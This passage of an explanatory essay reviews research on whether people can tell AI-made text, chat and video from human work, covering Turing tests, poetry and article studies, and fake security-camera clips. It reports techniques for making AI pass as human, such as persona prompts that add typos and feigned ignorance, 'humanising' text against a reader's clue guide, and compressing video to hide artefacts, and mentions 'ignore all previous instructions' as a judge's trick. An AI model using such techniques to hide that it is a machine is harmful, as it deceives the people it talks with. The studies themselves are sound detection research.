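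Participants judging the same texts disagreed about what grammatical mistakes meant. About 7% of the explanations gave mistakes as a reason to suspect AI, and 5% gave them as a reason to think a person was writing. On balance, participants wrongly treated mistakes as a sign of AI. Annotators found grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human profiles and 14.8% of the AI ones, and the gap was widest where the researchers had used GPT-3, the better of the two models. The opposite rule would hardly have helped, because a reader who took every profile with a grammatical problem to be human and every other profile to be AI would have been right only about 52% of the time.

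The markers' notes also contained better evidence than the participants used. The researchers tried a simple rule, labelling a profile as AI if at least one in three markers had found it nonsensical or repetitive, and were right 58.8% of the time. People could evidently notice useful differences when asked about them directly, but when asked who wrote the profile, they mixed in a lot of irrelevant evidence.

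### Text chosen to sound human

If many readers make the same mistakes, other people can predict those mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to guess how participants would judge a profile they had not yet seen. The programs were right only about 58% of the time, but that was enough to be useful. The researchers then had the language models write a large number of new profiles, kept the 20% that the programs rated most likely to pass as human, and showed 100 of these to new participants in each of three further experiments.

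Participants judged the chosen AI profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for unselected AI profiles and 51.7% for profiles written by people. Among freelancers' profiles, the chosen ones were judged human 71% of the time. At the rates of 65.7% and 51.7%, readers shown an equal mix of chosen AI profiles and real ones would be right only 43% of the time, and d′ would be about −0.4, slightly worse than for FLUX.1-dev's landscapes.

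One of the selected freelancer profiles introduces a mother of three and grandmother of two from Iowa, who is "very well at reading people". It mentions family, uses the first person and contains a grammatical error. The models were no better at writing in the last three experiments than in the first three. Selection made all the difference, by favouring whatever readers associate with people, whether or not people write that way. In Spence's terms, mentioning a grandchild could never have separated human writers from machines, because a machine can do it as easily as a person can.

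Jakesch and colleagues suggested giving AI systems a recognisable way of writing, an "AI accent". In *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Hancock compares this to recognising a regional accent, which takes a listener no effort. An AI accent would help when nobody minds the reader knowing that AI was used, but a person who wanted to hide this could have another tool rewrite the text without the accent.

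The particular features in the table may not apply to today's chatbots. The profiles were only 30 to 90 words long, and the researchers had trained the models on thousands of real profiles to write like each site's users. A chatbot answering a short request can show more of its own habits.

### Taking a text one likes for a person's work

Readers can also judge whether a person wrote a text by how much they enjoy it. In an experiment that Porter and Machery (2024) describe in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in the same poet's style. The poets ranged from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Participants correctly identified whether a poem was human or AI-written 46.6% of the time, and they judged the AI poems to be human more often than the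 poets' own.

The AI poems also got higher ratings for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and Porter and Machery found that this contributed to readers thinking a person had written them. They think the AI poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to understand, while readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine.

In a second experiment, described in a Nature Asia press release, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities. People told that the poems were AI-made rated them lower on 13 of the qualities than people told that a person had written them, regardless of the real author. People told nothing about the author preferred the AI poems. So people expected to like human poems more but liked the AI poems more when they didn't know the author, which makes them likely to misjudge who wrote a poem.

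Participants' preference for the AI poems doesn't mean that the poems were good. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied to the experiments in a paper titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). If Davis is right, participants preferred the poems because they were easy. They were still using quality to guess who wrote the poems, but they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Book buyers sometimes suspect that a book is AI-generated because they dislike it. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that 4.4% suspected AI authorship. Among critical reviews of books about generative AI, 13 of 37 did. Complaints about shallow content and poor presentation were much more common in the suspicious reviews than in other critical reviews.

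Some reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" as another word for formulaic. Others had better evidence. Some looked beyond the prose and found that the author didn't seem to exist, and others found pages of pasted chatbot replies. In a few cases, several reviewers independently made the same accusation about a book. Dibia didn't establish which books AI had written, so the reviews show how readers reason but not how often they are right.

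### How close to chance are ordinary readers?

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that asked people to tell AI content from human work. Accuracy varied widely but was mostly close to chance. It was clearly above 50% in only two of 24 estimates for text, compared with three of seven for images and all three for voices (some studies gave two estimates). Even with voices, the advantage can be small. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time.

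The figure of two out of 24 understates how well readers can identify AI text. Ramos counted an estimate as clearly above chance only if its whole margin of error lay above 50%, and calculated that margin from the number of participants, regardless of how many texts each had judged. Seven of the text studies had eight participants or fewer. With only two, even a perfect score misses this threshold, because the margin extends down to about 34%. Two studies missed it because they had only two participants. In one, both poetry experts identified the AI poem, and in the other, the two raters recognised AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

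Bigger studies still found that ordinary readers do badly. In one, 151 consumers judged 53% of restaurant reviews correctly, and in another, 60 trainee teachers judged 49.9% of school essays correctly. The main exception was a study of 576 Hungarian readers, who correctly identified whether a person or AI had written short narrative texts 66% of the time. The other text result above chance came from a small experiment on live conversation, in which participants knew their partner might be a machine.

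Ramos did not combine the results into a single average, because the studies differed too much in their texts, participants and methods. Ramos searched only one database, Scopus, and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 results, sorted by relevance, stopping there because the last 100 of these included no suitable studies.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes a larger experiment on news, which has its own problems. Visitors to a website called JudgeGPT use separate sliders to rate whether a person or a machine wrote a news item and whether the item is genuine or fake. Separating the two ratings is sensible, since both people and machines can write true or false stories. From 2,318 judgments by 1,054 participants, Loth and colleagues concluded that people cannot reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. The average rating was close to the middle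 of the scale for all six language models they tested, from GPT-4o to small models that anyone can download.

But about 98% of the items in JudgeGPT were machine-written, because Loth and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the models with one another. If participants saw items in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human-written news, too few to reveal a difference unless it was fairly large. The paper's numbers also conflict, because it says each participant judged five to 87 items, which would make at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318. JudgeGPT is better evidence that readers treat the six models alike than that they cannot tell any model's writing from a journalist's.

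All six of those models were old by 2026. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) used a more recent one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with Gemma 3, a small model that runs on a personal computer. Each model reworked six real posts from before 2020, following four different instructions. Each of 214 participants then saw one untouched post and three reworked ones. They were right 49.1% of the time, which Joos and colleagues describe as near chance.

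That description is too pessimistic, because three-quarters of the posts were reworked and the 49.1% counts every "don't know" as a wrong answer. Among participants who gave a definite answer, 50% called the reworked posts AI, while only 25% called the untouched ones AI. That gives a d′ of about 0.7, and the same readers would be right about 63% of the time on an equal mix. They noticed some difference, but they tended to assume a human author when unsure, and most of the posts weren't purely human. There were only six original posts, so part of the difference may come from those particular posts.

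One of the four instructions told the model not to sound like AI. Readers identified 44.6% of the resulting posts, slightly more than the 38.7% they identified when the model was simply told to refine the post. They also identified Claude's versions more often than Gemma's (48.9% against 37.2%), although they found Claude's more trustworthy. Joos and colleagues suggest that Claude's writing is more polished but also more recognisably AI.

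### Readers who work with language models every day

Averages like these can hide a few people who are very good. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. The researchers gave a language model the title, subtitle, source and length of each of these articles and had it write a counterpart on the same subject.

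Four of the first readers seldom or never used language models for writing. On the first batch, whose AI articles were written by GPT-4o, they had an average hit rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of 52%, though they rated their confidence at four out of five. A fifth reader, who edited AI text every day, made almost no mistakes. The researchers then hired four more people with similar experience, who did about as well. Together, the five experienced readers had a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 3%, which gives a d′ of about 3.3, compared with 0.1 for the inexperienced readers.

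The five experienced readers judged all 300 articles without any training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when they mistook an AI article for a human-written one. None of these articles were part of the studies Ramos reviewed.

The inexperienced readers made some of the same mistakes as the participants in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, believed that people write more grammatically than machines, and suspected anything neutral in tone. The experienced readers knew that people make more grammatical mistakes, and they suspected particular words that language models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", rather than fancy words in general. Using language models daily seems to replace people's vague ideas about machine writing with memories of how particular models write.

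The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. The structures they pointed to included "not only ... but also" and examples that always came in threes. They also mentioned flawless grammar, a lack of surprise or humour, and quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. One reader noticed the names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

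Russell and colleagues also tried to disguise the AI articles. They put one batch through an extra round of paraphrasing, and the majority vote still got all 60 right. For another batch, they paid the experienced readers to write down the clues they looked for, compiled these into a guidebook, and told the model o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it. The majority vote was again perfect on these "humanised" articles, though the readers were less confident. Humanising removed some clues but left or created others, such as a habit of giving everybody a title like "Dr." or "Prof.".

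The five readers were less reliable individually than as a group. One recognised only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the humanised ones, because they took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer. Contractions also misled the readers of online profiles. Another of the five caught 90% of the humanised articles but also mistook 23% of the human ones in that batch for AI. The vote was so accurate partly because the five looked at different things, so a disguise that fooled one seldom fooled three. Someone relying on a single experienced reader would not have that protection.

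Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human readers and the language models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models a single text and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Opus 5.5 could also name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so recent models still write in recognisable ways.

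The AI judges' reasons mostly matched features of AI writing that earlier researchers had described, which suggests that people could notice some of them too. But the judges may also detect patterns too faint for a reader to notice, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Even Claude Fable 5.2 had more trouble with text that people had drafted and AI had rewritten or polished, recognising 81% of it.

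Experienced readers can probably still recognise articles that a model has written from a short request, if they keep up with new models. One of the five readers had never used Claude and relied heavily on a list of words that AI overuses. This reader caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's, and the share of human articles they mistook for AI rose from zero to 30%.

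## Chatbots that pass for human by writing badly

The readers who recognised AI articles so well relied largely on habits that language models show by default. Someone who wants a chatbot to pass as a person can tell it to drop those habits, type carelessly and pretend to know less than it does. The idea goes back to the first proposal for testing a machine's intelligence.

### Mistakes on purpose

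In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is the person. Turing considered the objection that a judge could identify the machine by setting sums, because it would never get one wrong. He replied that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. In the paper's sample conversation, the judge asks for 34,957 plus 70,764, and the witness waits about 30 seconds before answering 105,621. That answer is 100 too low, though Turing doesn't comment on the error.

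Fast, exact sums can expose a machine because people can't do them, but a wrong answer could come from either.

Programmers soon applied the same trick to spelling. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest that began in 1991, rewarded the program that judges found most human. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, which had typing errors built in, won the first contest and fooled five of the ten judges. The Economist called this "artificial stupidity" and asked who needs a computer that can't type. The rules also helped Weintraub, because they let each entrant pick a single topic and he chose "whimsical conversation", where an odd reply raises little suspicion.

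Later contests gave judges more freedom, and errors still helped participants seem human. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) quotes a review of such tests by Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organised several of them. In one conversation, the judge correctly identified the human by their many spelling mistakes. Warwick and Shah concluded that an occasional mistake "seems to add human credibility".

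The best-known program of this period, Eugene Goostman, used errors differently. Vladimir Veselov and two other programmers created it in 2001 and presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, chatting in English as a second language. Veselov said in New Electronics' *Supercomputer passes Turing Test for the first time* that the boy could claim to know anything, but that at his age nobody would expect him to know everything. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, Goostman answered between two and four, perhaps three, and it gave the same answer for an ant.

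Goostman's mistakes were genuine. It could not count legs, and its programmers could not make it much cleverer, so they gave judges an innocent explanation for its errors. Weintraub's program, by contrast, could spell correctly and was deliberately crude.

In June 2014 a third of the 30 judges at a contest in London took the chatbot Goostman for a person. The organisers announced, in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that a computer had passed the test for the first time. PC Therapist had already fooled a larger share of judges in 1991. The organisers relied on Turing's forecast that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, not the test's criterion. With only 30 judges, a program that would fool anywhere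 from a fifth to a half of judges in general could also easily have got Goostman's result.

### A persona for GPT-4

Language models have the opposite problem from Goostman's, because their answers are too knowledgeable and too neatly written. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tried to hide this with a prompt. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) includes the full prompt, so readers can see what writing like a person meant in practice.

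The researchers told the model to be young, casual and a little sassy, to type mostly in lower case with hardly any punctuation, and to misspell words because it was typing so fast. It was never to write a full sentence when a word or two would do. It was to be bad at maths and willing to admit what it didn't know, much as Turing had suggested. They also told it not to overuse slang or spelling errors, especially early in the conversation, or sound as if it were playing a stereotype. Their software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 30-character message took roughly ten seconds to arrive.

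The researchers tried many prompts in an earlier exploratory experiment, picked the most successful and revised it after reading the transcripts.

In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, each judge chatted for up to five minutes with one witness, either a person or a program. Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and real people 67%. They called ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple fixed rules, human 22% of the time. Judges called real people human significantly more often than GPT-4, so Jones and Bergen's conclusion that people were no better than chance at identifying GPT-4 is a little too strong. On an equal mix of people and GPT-4, judges would have been right about 57% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.3.

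Judges cited linguistic style, including spelling, grammar, capitalization and tone, to explain 43% of their verdicts. Spelling and grammar errors were among their main reasons for deciding that a witness was human. When they judged a person or a GPT model to be AI, their most common reasons included forced personality and too much informality. Bad writing could therefore also make a witness seem like AI if it looked faked.

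### Choosing between a person and a machine

When judges see one witness at a time, a bias towards answering "human" makes the machines appear to do well. Turing's original version of the test, with a person and a machine side by side, avoids this because the judge knows that exactly one is human. The judge can also compare them directly.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first results released in 2025) reports an experiment with 284 participants. Of these, 126 were psychology students at the researchers' university and 158 were workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had up to five minutes to message both witnesses, one human and one AI, on a split screen, then chose the one they believed was human and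 gave a reason. This produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, and supplied practical information about the game and recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Before the main experiment, they had tried five prompts on seven models and chosen the strongest combinations.

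The table shows how often judges chose the machine as the human. Judges who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time.

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
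| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who compared GPT-4.5 playing a persona with a real person mistook the model for the human nearly three times out of four. This resembles the hyperrealism of synthetic faces. Jones and Bergen explain that judges rely on their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than an actual person does.

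Without the persona, the same model did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. They assumed that an AI would be polite, just as people assume that its writing will be polished. ELIZA happened to benefit from this assumption, which the persona prompt deliberately exploited.

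More time didn't help the judges much. In a later experiment, 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, with nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the persona to GPT-5, which judges chose as the human 59% of the time. They chose LLaMa 56% of the time and ELIZA 17%.

The students did better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask about campus life and current slang. Frequent chatbot users did no better than anyone else in any of these experiments, unlike the daily users who recognised nearly every AI article. A persona hides many of the habits that such users have learned to recognise, and a chat with a 300-character message limit offers far less text than an article.

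### What the judges went by

Judges in the five-minute games most often cited linguistic style, which came up in 27% of games. One judge gave the reason "they had a typo", and another said that a witness used more "humanly" language. Typos account for only part of the 27%, since the category covers more than errors. A further 23% of reasons concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions, and many judges said they just had a feeling.

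Judges often cited style, but it was not among the best guides. The most accurate verdicts cited how directly a witness dealt with questions, or something the witness didn't know. One judge chose a witness because "they made an error", which "made Witness B feel more human". Mistakes may still be useful clues, since ignorance is a flaw too, and judges who went by it were right more often than those who cited most other reasons.

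The difference may arise because misspellings are easier to fake than ignorance. A model can misspell a word in any message, whatever the judge has asked. To fake ignorance convincingly, it has to estimate whether an ordinary person would know the answer to each question the judge chooses. Giving the date of an obscure treaty would look as odd as failing to recognize a famous singer. Telling a model that it isn't very knowledgeable doesn't specify which facts an ordinary person would know.

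However, the averages cover games against all the machines, including those with the plain prompt. A judge who picked the witness who knew less as the human could easily be right against GPT-4o without a persona, but might do worse against GPT-4.5 in character. The judges who cited ignorance may also have been better at the game in general.

Judges who typed nonsense or tried a standard trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate, but few did this. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least useful tactics. In the 2024 experiment, judges had been right in 75% of the games in which they asked about human experiences. The two experiments used different designs and models, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove that models got better at answering such questions. But models have many written accounts of love and bereavement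 to draw on, so these questions are unlikely to expose them for long.

### Did the errors do it?

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes like a human would, not by showing knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The persona changed the model's age, temperament, interests and vocabulary as well as its typing. Nobody tested the same character with perfect spelling, or the plain prompt with a few typos, so the rise from 36% to 73% is the effect of the whole persona. Jones and Bergen leave it to future research to determine which prompt features matter. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have equalled GPT-4.5 if asked to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

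"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues that superficial tricks can't fully explain why the persona worked. To win, a witness has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with, so the paper reasons that superficial features might make a machine lose but could not be enough to make it win. It is right that the model has to hold up a conversation, since nonsensical answers would lose whatever their spelling. But style could still play a large part. Suppose judges saw no difference in what the witnesses said, chose the model for its style in 46% of the games, and guessed in the rest. The model would win 73% of the games.

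Other experiments give some idea of how much typos matter by themselves. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked people and two GPT models to explain the behaviour of characters in short stories. Nobody told the models to write like people. Each of 3,824 judges then saw one human answer and one AI answer to the same question and had to pick out either the human one or the AI one. Both models' answers had fewer typos than the human answers. GPT-4's were also longer, and GPT-5's had denser punctuation. A statistical model using 12 such features correctly distinguished the human answer from the AI one about 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

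Human judges did much worse. When they had to find the human answer, their d′ fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. They still treated long answers as a sign of AI, although GPT-5's answers had stopped being noticeably longer than people's. They also gave little weight to typos and punctuation. Zhao and colleagues suspect that judges were applying rules they had learned from older models. Judges who frequently used chatbots came closer to weighting these cues correctly, but only when they had to find the AI answer.

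Typos are good evidence of a human writer when the machine is writing normally, and people underuse them. A one-line persona prompt can remove that evidence, though how much it removes depends on the model. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and several AI agents chatted in online rooms, and the people made about twice as many spelling errors as the agents. One model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, came close to the human rate.

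Even a twofold difference can mislead a judge who ignores the base rate. People wrote only about 5% to 40% of the messages in most of those rooms. If people write a fifth of the messages and misspell twice as often per message as machines do, machines still produce two misspelt messages for every one from a person, so a judge who took every misspelling as human would be wrong two times out of three.

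### Colloquial Finnish

Almost all of this evidence comes from people in the United States chatting in English with models playing characters that researchers had written. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, changed both the setting and the use of researcher-written characters. They expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones, because language models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language.

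They ran their test in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. Each of the 36 participants was a judge in one game and the human witness in another. The judge wrote a question, saw one answer from a person and one from the model, chose between them and gave a reason. The judge repeated this at least three times before making a final choice. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes.

The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. Its prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35, and advised using some incomplete sentences, small hesitations and inconsistencies, and not writing too formally or too perfectly. Bergen had said that earlier models could appear human but perhaps could not work out what that would take. But ChatGPT 5.2 came up with much the same instructions that Jones and Bergen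 had reached by trial and error. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human answer, which removed a clue that judges might have used.

In their final choices, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Over all 178 question rounds, they were right in 66, wrong in 70 and undecided in 42. Both results are close to what guessing would produce. But with only 33 decided final choices, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, so they may have had a modest ability to tell chatbots from humans that the test could not detect.

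The judges' reasons are more informative than their score. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the rounds by the judge's reason, though the two researchers initially agreed on only 61% of cases. They scored each group from −1 (every judgment wrong) to 1 (every judgment right).

| What judges went on | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
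| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or presumed limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and situation | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges went by language in their first round, the only approach with which they did significantly worse than chance. Across 23 rounds, 16 of them took colloquial Finnish as the sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In one round, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One suggested taking up exercise early and buying Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to worry so much about what people think, left out a comma and used a spoken form of a verb, similar to "gonna". The judge took the second answer for a human's because of the comma and the verb, but the model had written it.

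Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier imitation games, in which sociologists asked people from one social group to pass as members of another. Everyday Finnish was hard to fake because an outsider needs years among Finns to pick it up. ChatGPT 5.2 could produce it on request, while the human witnesses often wrote more formally, perhaps because they were answering questions for a university. In the 17 rounds where judges relied on colloquial Finnish and reached a decision, they would have been right 15 times if they had instead attributed the more colloquial answer to the machine. That rule would stop working once someone asked the model for slightly stiffer Finnish.

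## Fake videos that look badly filmed

On 27 July 2025, a TikTok user posted an AI-generated clip of six rabbits bouncing on a trampoline in the dark, with a caption that presented it as home security camera footage. The clip drew 57 million views in a day and has since passed 240 million. *FAKE Viral Security Camera Video Shows Bunnies Hopping On a Trampoline* (Lead Stories, 2025) identifies two errors. Five seconds in, the rabbit furthest from the camera jumps up and merges into the one beside it, leaving five. Just before the end, another rabbit changes shape.

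Anyone could have found the first error by counting the rabbits, but few people had a reason to. A viewer who saw two rabbits blur together could blame the dark or the supposed camera's cheap lens, much as judges could attribute Eugene Goostman's mistakes to his age. 404 Media's *AI Bunnies on Trampoline Causing Crisis of Confidence on TikTok* describes the reaction of a generation of users who had thought AI couldn't fool them. Some worried that if they had fallen for this, many more people would fall for online scams.

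Clips like this are still circulating. In October 2026, a supposed security video of a bull shark splashing in a Florida canal spread widely enough that Lead Stories debunked it in *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock* (2026). The video spread even though its creator had labelled it as AI on TikTok and Facebook, and Meta had labelled it on Instagram.

### Too polished or too grainy

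In October 2025, soon after OpenAI released its video app Sora, news organisations published conflicting advice on spotting AI videos. In The Star's *AI video generators are now so good*, reprinted from the New York Times, Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people what AI can do, warned that any video resembling a Hollywood production could be fake, because AI models have learned largely from films and television programmes posted online. In a BBC article, Hany Farid, the Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the experiments with synthetic faces and cloned voices described earlier, recommended being suspicious of grainy or blurred video.

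Hansen's advice is a version of the polish rule. Farid's resembles the flaw rule, except that grain is suspicious because it may hide the generator's artefacts, not because it is one. A month later, in Michigan Public's *AI video slop is everywhere, take our quiz* (2025), Farid also gave polish rules. AI clips tend to frame their subject perfectly, the action starts and stops cleanly, and the camera may follow a running animal too smoothly. Farid said one fake in the quiz, of a New York police officer shouting at immigration agents, had an "almost professional look". These rules don't contradict the advice about grain, because a clip can be well staged and badly recorded.

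Advice to suspect film-like clips and advice to suspect grainy ones can both be sound, because some AI clips look the way the generator made them and others have lost quality since, by accident or on purpose. Suppose that 30 of every 100 AI clips in a feed look like scenes from a film and 40 are grainy, while 10 of every 100 real clips look like films and 30 are grainy. If the feed has equal numbers of AI and real clips, someone who calls only the film-like clips AI is right 60% of the time. Calling only the grainy clips AI is right 55% of the time, and calling both kinds AI is right 65% of the time.

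Each rule is better than guessing, but neither is enough to identify a fake. Someone who follows both will wrongly accuse 40% of real clips of being AI-made. If only 50 of every 1,000 clips are AI-made, about eleven out of twelve of that person's accusations will be wrong. The rules' usefulness also depends on the type of video. Nearly all genuine security footage is grainy and nearly all genuine film trailers are polished, so grain is no reason to doubt a doorbell camera clip, and polish is no reason to doubt a trailer.

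Farid told Michigan Public that the best clue was a video's length, not its grain or polish. Most companies limit AI videos to eight or ten seconds because long ones take a lot of computing. In Spence's terms, length was a reasonable signal, since an extra minute costs almost nothing to film on a phone but a good deal to generate. However, people can join short clips together, and longer videos will become cheaper to generate. A short clip can also be real, because many home security cameras record only when something moves. Farid said in The Star that any advice on spotting AI video would be short-lived.

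### How poor footage hides errors

A frame of high-definition video has about two million pixels, and a frame of low-resolution video, at 640 by 360, has a ninth as many. A finger 12 pixels wide in high definition is four pixels wide at the lower resolution, too few to show whether it bends the wrong way or merges with the next finger.

Compression also removes detail, by dividing each frame into small blocks and rounding off the finest detail in each. For most frames, it stores only how the blocks have changed since an earlier frame. Heavier compression loses more of the texture, small lettering and slight flicker where many AI artefacts appear. It also adds faults to both real and fake footage, such as visible squares, smeared edges and patches that stick and then jump.

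Social networks recompress a video each time someone uploads it. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared a frame from a real video with an AI-generated version of it. At first, the AI frame had faint traces of its origin in smooth areas such as sky and smoke. After 20 rounds of simulated reposting, the traces were gone, and the fine noise in the two frames was nearly identical. So the maker of a fake may not have to degrade the picture, since sharing the clip will do it. The maker can also shrink and compress the clip in seconds, for free.

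Viewers have good reasons to expect security and phone footage to look poor. Security cameras record for long periods in bad light, and their owners want to store all the footage cheaply. People film on their phones in a hurry, often at night, then send the videos through messaging apps that compress them. Someone who has watched a lot of real security footage would find a sharp, well-lit clip stranger than a murky one.

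In the earlier example, 60 of 100 AI items and 10 of 100 real ones had flaws, so a viewer who followed the flaw rule was right 75% of the time. Suppose the items are now video clips, and blur hides the flaws in three-quarters of the flawed AI clips. The viewer is now right about 90 real clips but only 15 AI ones, or 52.5% of the time.

Suppose the viewer also mistakes compression blocks for generator errors, and so calls 30 of the 100 real clips fake instead of 10. The viewer then judges 15 AI clips and 70 real ones correctly, or 42.5% of the total, which is worse than chance. Sensitivity (d′) falls from about 1.5 to 0.25 and then to −0.5, although the generator makes as many errors as before.

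Blur hides some errors better than others. The vanishing rabbit was large enough that compression wouldn't hide its disappearance. Errors in movement seem to help viewers spot fakes. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), participants correctly judged 70.8% of physics clips, which showed things like moving balls, and 62.0% of professional videos. The two sets may have differed in other ways, but the result gives some hope that viewers can spot fakes by ignoring texture and checking whether a video ends with as many objects as it started with.

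### Only one experiment changed the picture

The example only assumes how much blur hides. Measuring it requires showing people the same kind of material at different levels of quality. Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) did this in *FaceForensics++* with an early generation of fakes. They altered the faces in 1,000 YouTube videos with three programs. Two replaced a person's face with someone else's, and the third gave a person somebody else's expressions. The researchers saved each video uncompressed, lightly compressed and heavily compressed.

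In one study, 143 participants, mostly computer science students, each judged 60 images, half real and half fake, of varying quality. They were right 72% of the time on uncompressed images, 71% on lightly compressed ones and 61% on heavily compressed ones. Light compression, which was close to invisible, made almost no difference. Going from light to heavy compression roughly halved their advantage over guessing, from 21 percentage points to 11.

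The participants saw single frames for two, four or six seconds, not moving clips. Movement might have helped them by revealing a face that slips or flickers, or compression might have hidden that too. The fakes were also made with an older method, in which a program pastes a new face onto real footage. Becker, Conduit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* that one sign of such a fake is a face that looks blurrier than the video around it. Compressing the whole clip blurs everything and hides the mismatch. A generator that makes the entire scene leaves no such join, so compression might do less to disguise its clips.

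Becker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people caught 24% of high-quality deepfakes and 71% of low-quality ones. (A deepfake is usually a video that uses AI to make a person appear to do or say something they didn't.) In that experiment, "quality" means how well somebody made the fake, so the result need not conflict with what Rössler and colleagues found. A clumsy fake is easier to spot in good footage than in bad footage.

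Other researchers have asked people whether they pay attention to quality. For *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,035 people in the United States, including school pupils, university students, teachers, school principals and other adults. Each person watched four 10- to 15-second clips of people talking about climate change, among them the activist Greta Thunberg and the sceptical meteorologist Richard Lindzen. Each clip was either authentic or a deepfake in which the speaker argued the opposite of their real view. After each clip, participants said whether they thought it was real and what they based their answer on.

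Adults, principals and teachers who said they had considered the video's overall quality were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to recognise a deepfake. However, teachers who did so were 13 points less likely to recognise authentic clips. The estimates for the other two groups were also negative, though they could be due to chance. On an equal mix of real and fake clips, the net gain in accuracy is about 4 points for teachers, 6 for other adults and 10 for principals. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from being more willing to call clips fake.

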